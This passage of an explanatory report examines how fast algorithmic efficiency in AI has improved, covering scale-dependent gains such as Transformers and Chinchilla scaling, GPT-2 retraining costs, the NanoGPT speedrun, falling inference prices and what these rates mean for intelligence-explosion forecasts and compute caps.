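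The LSTM falls further behind as models improve. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. This ratio more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating the trend to the scale of 2017's models gives a ratio of about 77.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for deciding whether to use a fixed amount of compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

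In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should use about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 32 times each in this case. People call the second rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained with it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a count that left out some of the parameters, and an unsuitable learning-rate schedule.

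Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula, which has the same form as the scaling law Ho used, to calculate the effect of the error. The table applies their equations to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they use for 2023.

| | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss from too small a model | 0.09 | 0.19 |
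| Loss from too little data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total loss, including the unavoidable 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.12 |

A model that followed Chinchilla scaling could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, while one that followed Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much. By the same equations, the two rules do equally well at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the factor rises to about 7 at 10²³ FLOP, so Kaplan's mistake had little effect when he made it but mattered more as training compute grew.

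This calculation compares two rules, and nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's closely. If many had already trained smaller models on more text, the real gain was less than calculated.

### The total at 2023 scale

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gains since the LSTM are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
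| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

An LSTM would therefore need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match such a model. A factor of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1 times a year, or a doubling about every 11 months. Ho's factor of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and better data, better tokenizers or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

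Many articles quote larger totals from earlier versions of the paper. The first version extended the lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the scale of 2025, and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, about twice the current figure for the same years. The share from the two scale-dependent changes has fallen only slightly, from 91% in the first version, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where Gundlach works, to 88% now.

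### Small models and Moore's Law

For small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain could be only about 20-fold. They compare this with a factor of 32 from ten years of Moore's Law, but their algorithmic gains cover eleven years, which makes the comparison slightly worse for algorithms:

| Eleven years of progress | Gain |
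|---|---|
| Algorithms at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 |
| AI chips, performance per dollar, doubling every 1.7 years | 89 |
| Moore's Law, 1975 version | 45 |
| Algorithms at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 |

However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is less than a twentieth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012, and nobody builds useful language models with so little.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through a larger case using figures from the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, the gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold for models that grew with the largest training runs, a doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and almost all of it came from the switch to Transformers at the start. By the paper's current figures, the other changes together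 gave less than a 3-fold gain at that scale, a slower pace than Moore's Law.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale-dependent improvements can make algorithms appear to progress even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year and changes only the compute, multiplying it by 4.1 each year, the historical rate for notable models. The gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. The gain over a dense Transformer, which runs the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2. The table assumes that the gain over an LSTM starts at a factor of 1,000.

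| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 4,330 times as much compute to match the fourth model. But the 63% a year doesn't measure how fast researchers found better methods, since they found none. Chess has the same problem: Stockfish's advantage over Rebel 6 was a factor of 800 at one level of play and tens of millions at another.

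*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that Ho's estimate is mostly this kind of illusion. Because his equation doesn't account for scale dependence, it attributes the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs to the passage of time.

### Five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of the argument is its extrapolation far beyond the experiments. Judging by their parameter counts, the largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fit starts at 10¹⁶, so the LSTM's slope comes from about one order of magnitude of compute, and the 2023 estimate extends it by another five. Epoch AI called the similar extrapolation in the first version "heroic" and noted that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

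Small errors in the slopes matter enormously over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the slopes a quarter larger or smaller:

| What stays fixed while the slope changes | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient *A* | 17 | 2.16 million |

The upper row is the fairer test, because changing the slope while keeping *A* also changes the predicted losses at the scales the team measured, where the fit is very good. But even in the upper row, the estimated gain ranges from 1.75 to 2.6 times a year. Both ends of that range are faster than Moore's Law, and the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain throughout, so those two conclusions are much safer than the figure of 3,360.

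The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach's team made a serious effort to tune the LSTM. It tested learning rates at eleven model sizes and used the fitted trend to set the rate for every run, found that one layer worked better than two, and dropped a traditional setting that hurt the LSTM. But it mostly followed a well-known 2017 recipe that adjusts the network over stretches of only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformers. The team acknowledges that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slope. Researchers also thought for a long time that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed that gap with the right settings.

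Some independent evidence supports this. Researchers who modelled speech had earlier found that loss falls faster with scale for Transformers than for LSTMs. Another team estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers was worth a factor of 20 to 50 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is somewhat below the 77 that Gundlach's lines give for the scale of 2017 but far above what anyone measured on the smallest models.

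Mixture of experts could instead raise the total. The paper treats its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Simpler comparisons might miss this, according to a commenter on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, because a mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses than a dense model does. Training both on the same amount of text would therefore underestimate the gain. If the larger estimates are right, recent progress has been faster and more dependent on scale than the paper reports.

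### What better data contributes

The experiments held the training text fixed, so they could not show what better data contributes. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

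At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, and together they amount to a factor of 44 in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. The gain from better models alone is smaller than the factor of 8 that Moore's Law would give over the same period. That 3.7-fold gain is roughly what Gundlach's results would suggest, because the 2019 baseline, GPT-2, was already a Transformer.

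Data quality may matter less for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost any text and mainly need more of it. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering data stops helping once there is enough compute. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks as training runs grow, unlike gains that increase with scale.

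Scale dependence also can't explain all recent progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.

### If training compute stopped growing

These findings matter most for forecasts in which software improves while hardware stands still. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own successors faster and faster without any additional chips. Many models of this process depend on a number called *r*:

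*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. If it is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, and progress slows.

If growing compute produced part of the measured efficiency gains, *r* is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach's work for progress of 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but 1.5 times at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is less than half the first, so using it instead would cut *r* by more than half. According to the Epoch AI post, this problem makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

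But the small-scale rate is probably too low. A company that stopped expanding at 10²⁵ FLOP would still get the full large-scale benefit of anything it discovered afterward. It would lose only the value its existing methods would have gained from further expansion.

Forethought argues that the findings could even make a software-only explosion more likely. Some methods may work only above a certain scale, so a future company with far more compute might find many that nobody can detect today. One commenter on the MIT FutureTech post took the result as strong evidence that such an explosion would be slow or wouldn't happen. Another replied that if two changes made most of the difference, nobody can say what a third would do. Two examples are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

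The same question affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. If efficiency triples every year at every scale, a run at the cap in five years will match one 243 times larger today, and a cap without limits on research soon becomes useless. If efficiency under the cap doubles only every 13 months, the factor is about 25. Forethought concludes that a cap would hold longer than people had assumed, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

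### Davidson's calculation

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that measured progress is biased upward but expects the bias to be small. He guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's rather than with LSTMs, and compute grows only a few-fold in a year.

In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The company measures the year's progress by asking how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. To remove the effect of growing compute, it asks how much they would need to match a smaller model built with 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP.

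| Model built with 2026 methods | Compute used | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| At 2025's compute | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

The corrected gain is 2.5 instead of 3.3. This method also solves the problem of the unchanging Transformer, because a company that discovered nothing would measure a gain of 1.

How much the remaining bias matters depends on how close *r* is to 1. The logarithm of 2.5 is about three quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so the correction reduces *r* by about a quarter. An *r* of 2 would fall to 1.5, which is still high enough to predict an explosion, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is too low.

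Davidson's invented numbers probably exaggerate the bias, however. In his example, tripling the compute raises the gain by a third. On Gundlach's fitted lines, tripling the compute widens the gap between LSTMs and Transformers by 40% to 50%. The new methods in Davidson's example therefore change the slope in one year nearly as much as the Transformer did, and in most years the change is much smaller.

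The calculation leaves out methods that help only at large scale. These can look useless in a small test, so researchers whose compute stays fixed might never find them. Davidson's conclusion also depends on his guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

More precise data on the rate of efficiency progress could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion would occur. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with compute and human labour held fixed, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined.

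## Costs in dollars: retraining GPT-2 and running a model of fixed ability

The dollar cost of a result reflects both better algorithms and better hardware. It also depends on how fully a program uses the chip it runs on:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per dollar × share of the peak that the program reaches)

Halving the operations saves as much as doubling either of the other two quantities, so all three can go into one comparison. But prices also include the seller's profit, which is neither hardware nor software.

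### From $43,000 to $672

In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 accelerators. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that this would have cost about $43,000 at the rental price of the time, $8 an hour per accelerator. In July 2024 Karpathy trained a network of the same size in 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

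Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post from 2026, puts the original cost at $43,000 to $50,000 and divides the saving into three factors:

- **Cheaper hardware, about 10 times.** A TPU v3 had a peak of 420 trillion operations a second and cost $8 an hour. An H100 has a listed peak of 1,979 trillion and cost $3.44 an hour. That is 11 times as many operations per dollar, which Gundlach rounds to 10.
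- **Fewer operations, about 3 times.** GPT-2 read about 100 billion tokens, probably in ten or so passes through the same text. Karpathy's version matched it after fewer than 30 billion on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage.
- **Better use of the chips.** This is whatever remains.

Dividing $50,000 by 10 for hardware and then by 3 gives $1,667, which is 2.5 times the actual $672. Gundlach reports this remaining factor as 2.25, which follows from the unrounded hardware factor of 11. Starting from $43,000 instead gives a remaining factor of 1.9 to 2.1. Measured in doublings, hardware supplied a little over half of the saving, and the two kinds of software progress supplied the rest.

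That conclusion depends on the H100's listed peak, which assumes a mode where half the entries in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training uses full matrices, for which the H100's peak is half as high. Using that lower peak, hardware contributed a factor of about 5.5 and better use of the chips about 4.5. Hardware is still the largest of the three factors, but the two software factors together multiply to almost 14.

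The remainder is easier to understand as a share of peak speed. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-2 took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Over a week on 32 accelerators, that works out to 46 trillion operations a second per accelerator, or 11% of the peak. Karpathy's run used a third as many operations and reached about 430 trillion a second on each H100, which is 22% of the listed peak and 44% of the peak for dense matrices.

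The least certain figure is the number of times GPT-2 went through its training text, which OpenAI did not report. Other papers give 12, 20 or 100 passes. At 20 passes, the saving in operations doubles to about 6 and the remainder falls to about 1, which would mean that people got no better at using chips in five years. Gundlach rejects the higher counts partly because they produce such results. This is sensible, but it means the remainder is not independent evidence. He warns that the prices and the number of passes could each easily be off by a factor of four.

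The remainder can also be low despite a lot of engineering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping new chips busy takes constant work as they get faster and developers link more of them together. If that work keeps the chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the calculation counts the whole gain as hardware progress.

Both networks were the same size, so training the new one took fewer operations only because it processed less text. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and didn't repeat it many times. Gundlach suspects that how developers use data mattered more than its quality, and that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute by collecting more text of the same kind. FineWeb-Edu may also happen to suit HellaSwag.

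### Cheaper runs on the same chips

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, does not have to copy GPT-2's design. The goal is to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in the least time on eight H100s. Willison, in *nanochat*, reported the 12-hour run in October 2025. The next two times come from Karpathy's leaderboard, which Mintlify reproduces, and the last from RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects.

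| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (GPT-2's own design) | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 |
| February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 |
| March 2026 | 1.65 | $40 |

(The costs from October 2025 onward assume a rent of $24 an hour.)

Karpathy calculated in January 2026 that the cost of retraining GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By March the total drop had reached almost 1,100-fold.

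These later savings came almost entirely from software. The type of chip stayed the same and the rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour, while the running time fell by a factor of 14.5. Over the whole period from 2019, software accounts for a factor of about 86, and hardware and cheaper rent for about 13, even using the H100's listed peak speed. Hardware contributed most up to 2024, but software had overtaken it by 2026. The change of test from HellaSwag to CORE makes the later factor somewhat uncertain, but probably not enough to put hardware back ahead.

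Some of the software gain would be impossible on older chips. One of the February improvements used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 has special circuits.

The same budget also buys a better model than it used to. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (September 2026) reported a CORE score of 0.384, compared with 0.310 for an earlier nanochat model that cost about $1,000 and 0.257 for GPT-2. Vergnes used Nvidia's newer B200 chips, so part of that improvement came from hardware.

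### The NanoGPT speed contest

Many of nanochat's improvements came from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a standard collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100s. The model must be close in size to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each record comes with its code and training logs, so the contest is one of the best-documented cases of algorithmic progress.

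| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026, before the latest record | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. The best-known invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But most of the speed-up came from changes that METR judged shallow or moderate. One record was about 30% faster mainly because a contestant switched to a newly released library for attention.

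Gundlach had Claude sort the records by type and found that changes to the network's architecture contributed most. He also used AI models to estimate the FLOP used for each record, and concluded that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, including faster code and lower precision, gave a speedup of only 1.1 times.

Gundlach's figure for engineering looks too low. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the approximate seconds saved by each change during part of 2025. Machine-learning changes saved 19 seconds in total and engineering changes saved 9. Engineering cut the time by about 5% in one quarter, roughly half of what Gundlach allows for the whole contest. Still, in both sources, machine-learning changes contributed more than engineering.

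The measured rate of progress depends on the starting date. The speed-up to March 2026 took 22 months, a rate of about 6.5 times a year. But the original program followed GPT-2's design, and many early records added techniques that researchers had published since 2019. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over seven years and gets 1.6 times a year in operations, or a doubling every 17 months. This is slightly faster than Moore's Law and the improvement in the price-performance of AI chips.

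He notes that 1.6 times a year is close to the 1.58 that his experiments with old and new designs imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is probably a coincidence, because from 2019 to 2023, the period both estimates cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain while the contest's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain.

METR cites a much larger estimate, by Whitfill, that training GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware after 2019. Whitfill and Gundlach find that the number of operations needed fell at about the same yearly rate, which compounds to a factor of roughly 27 to 41. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would have to come from getting more operations per second out of the same chip, for example with 16-bit arithmetic. METR compares the 707 with a factor of 75 from Gundlach, but the 75 seems to be $50,000 divided by $672. If so, it includes cheaper hardware and stops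 in 2024, so the two factors measure different things.

### The six-second record

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how the latest record cut training time by 83% in a single step. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which token follows each short sequence of tokens, or n-gram, in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

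A passage that appears only once or twice is hard for a small network to memorize, but a table can store it exactly. On a set of passages that included a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the model's loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and between 0.03 and 0.19 with them. Most of the overall improvement came from more ordinary repetition, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

This improves the prediction of web text and may be useful elsewhere. But the contest uses loss as a measure of ability, and looking up familiar sentences lowers the loss without making the network better at predicting unfamiliar ones. By Gundlach's seven-year count, the new record would raise progress in running time to 2.4 times a year, but it would be a mistake to apply that rate to language models in general.

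Other records exploit the test more openly. One change rules out impossible continuations only when the program measures the final loss, and another adjusts a limit to fit the lengths of documents in FineWeb. The contest also rewards tricks that work at only one model size. Gundlach cites the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, who says that some of the techniques are unlikely to work on larger models. Gains at 1.5 billion parameters nevertheless look only slightly smaller than those at 124 million. Nanochat's leaderboard accepts only changes that work across model sizes.

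Because everyone trains on the same text, the contest mostly excludes progress in data. Gundlach estimates that including it would multiply the gain by about 10 and raise the yearly rate to 2.2. He considers the factor of 10 hard to interpret because it depends on the same uncertain account of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

The cost of a run also leaves out the cost of the research. A later report from METR (2026) uses interviews with two frequent contributors to estimate that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Cutting the training time from 214 seconds to 86 took about 90 such steps, or some $230,000 of labour. At $24 per hour of computing time, this reduced the cost of a run from $1.43 to $0.57. That saving would not justify the labour for GPT-2 alone, but a 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million.

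### The price of a fixed score

After training, a model costs money each time someone uses it. Companies usually charge by the token for the text a user sends and the text the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of a given ability falls. They collected old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

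log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) each year.

Prices may fall only because companies have accepted lower profits. To reduce this effect, the team repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. The team then divided the yearly fall in model prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

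| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open models only | Open models, after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 times (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 times (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

On these estimates, algorithms cut the price of running an open model of fixed ability by a factor of about 3 each year, and hardware cut it by a factor of about 1.4. Measured in halvings, algorithms supplied about three quarters of the fall in price. They contributed much more here than in the 2024 copy of GPT-2, partly because a seller can switch to a smaller or better-designed model as long as it gets the same score.

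The exact hardware factor makes little difference. The team divided by 1.43, treating Rahman's estimate as a 30% yearly fall in price. But Rahman estimated that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5. Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% gives 3.1.

A bigger problem is that chips may have improved more at running models than in arithmetic speed. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as its arithmetic capacity did. If hardware had the same extra advantage in 2024 and 2025, algorithms' contribution would fall from about 3 times a year to less than 2.

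The choice of models matters even more. The table covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With every open model included, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues answer that developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that a careful buyer would ignore the ones that cost more and score less. That is a good reason to study the best offers, but keeping only models that improved on score or price also makes a fast decline more likely. The figure of 3 describes the best available deal, and the average model improved more slowly.

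### Other price estimates

Prices fall faster for harder tasks. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, and by a factor of 40 for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. That analysis compared prices per token, which overstates the saving when newer models write more tokens per answer.

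More recent work falls between these estimates. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the price of achieving a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks had fallen by an average factor of 13 a year since 2023. This average includes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, so it is comparable with the factor of 5 to 12 in the first column of the table, not the factor of 3 for algorithms.

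List prices that aren't adjusted for ability fall much more slowly. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 in 2026. That is a fall of only about 2 times a year, but Luna is a far better model. Luna also costs a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. It beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both and lost on 14. It did best on office work and multi-step tasks, but scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82% on a test of recalling details from long texts. Whether the price of GPT-5.5's ability fell fivefold in eleven weeks therefore depends on what the buyer needs.

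Genewein and colleagues multiply a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.5-fold gain from hardware and round down, so the cost of a fixed task falls 4-fold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If the gain from algorithms were 1.5, the low end of the GPQA-Diamond interval, and the hardware gain were unchanged, the job would cost about $300,000. The original data cover only 19 months. Tadepalli's simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* use the same price-based estimate of 3.2, and he notes that sources disagree about the rate of efficiency progress by a factor of ten.

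### What prices hide

The price of reaching a fixed score on AIME fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models, but by 4.7 a year across open ones. Profit margins probably explain much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond the two rates are almost the same, so the effect of competition is hard to estimate.

Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a price list doesn't show which of the other prices are subsidized. They also excluded price increases, because these usually happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. This may be reasonable, but it can only make the measured decline faster.

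Small models often get their ability from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. The small model gives similar answers with far fewer operations, and *The Price of Progress* counts this as algorithmic progress. But the price of an answer doesn't have to cover the cost of the larger model. In an invented example, a company spends $100 million to train a large model, and a small model trained on its output gives 10 billion answers at 0.1 cents each. Training the large model adds 1 cent per answer, so the full cost is 11 times the running cost. If the company needed the large model anyway, it can fairly leave that cost out. Even then, the saving depends on someone paying for the larger training run, and might shrink if training compute stopped growing.

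Longer reasoning makes answers more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per million tokens falls from $10 to $2, but the new model writes 20,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the cost of an answer rises from 1 cent to 4. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the cost of running the whole benchmark. They found that the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, while the cost of matching any earlier model fell. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the apparent progress disappeared once they held the cost constant.

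The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. He thinks training models to reason mainly teaches them to make use of longer answers, so users pay for the improvement again with every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his argument rests on little data and that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Falling prices make last year's best answers cheap, but people who always want the newest model have been paying more.

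## Frontier language models from 2023 to 2026

Only a few companies can build the newest models, and since 2023 they have published little about how they do it. Outsiders estimate progress from each model's release date, benchmark scores and a rough figure for its training compute. Estimates made this way since 2025 range from about 3 to 60 times a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, by 1.5 times a year, but better algorithms may account for only a small part of the estimated progress.

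In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI studied models released between 2023 and 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied three methods to a large collection of benchmark results. Anson Ho, who also led the study of language models up to 2023, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave his best guess.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Doubling time |
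|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, median | 16 times | | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | | 2 months |
| Scher, forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2–200 | 3 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6 times | 2–50 | 5 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct observation | 10 times | 2–400 | 4 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, ordinary regression | 20 times | 7–40 | 3 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 4 months |
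| AI chips, performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.4–1.7 | 21 months |

Scher's forecast and Ho's guess have 80% intervals, though Ho warned that his number might change from day to day. The *Rosetta Stone* ranges for the main method and the regression are 95% intervals, while the range for direct observation runs from the lowest estimate to the highest.

### A line through the cheapest models

Scher's method starts with a score on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. He took the models that had reached that score and kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. With invented numbers, the data for one score might be:

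| Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | On the line? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 × 10²⁴ | Yes, as the first to reach the score |
| June 2024 | 2 × 10²⁵ | No, because it used more than the first |
| January 2025 | 5 × 10²³ | Yes |

The compute needed fell 16-fold in a year. The method can only produce a decline, because it excludes every model that used more compute than an earlier one.

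Each score gives its own rate, so Scher had to combine them. The median was 16 times a year, while averaging the logarithms, with weights he chose by judgement, gave 60 times a year. Extreme rates affect such an average much more than a median. For example, rates of 4, 16 and 1,000 have a median of 16, but averaging their logarithms with equal weights gives 40.

Extreme rates are common because few models have both a known score and a usable compute estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A five-fold saving in one month compounds to 5¹², or 244 million times a year. The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two releases:

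| Time between the releases | Yearly rate implied by a five-fold saving |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 244 million times |
| 3 months | 625 times |
| 6 months | 25 times |
| 12 months | 5 times |

If GPT-5 had come out two months earlier, Grok 4 would not have been on the line. The saving probably reflects a difference between two companies at about the same time, and is very weak evidence of how fast either was improving. Ho dismisses such cases as outliers and relies on the median across many lines, but he says they reduce his trust in the method.

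### A fitted model of capability, compute and time

The other method estimates the effect of compute on ability and credits the remaining improvement to software. It needs a measure of ability that works over many years, which is difficult because models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores and this equation:

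score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, it scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

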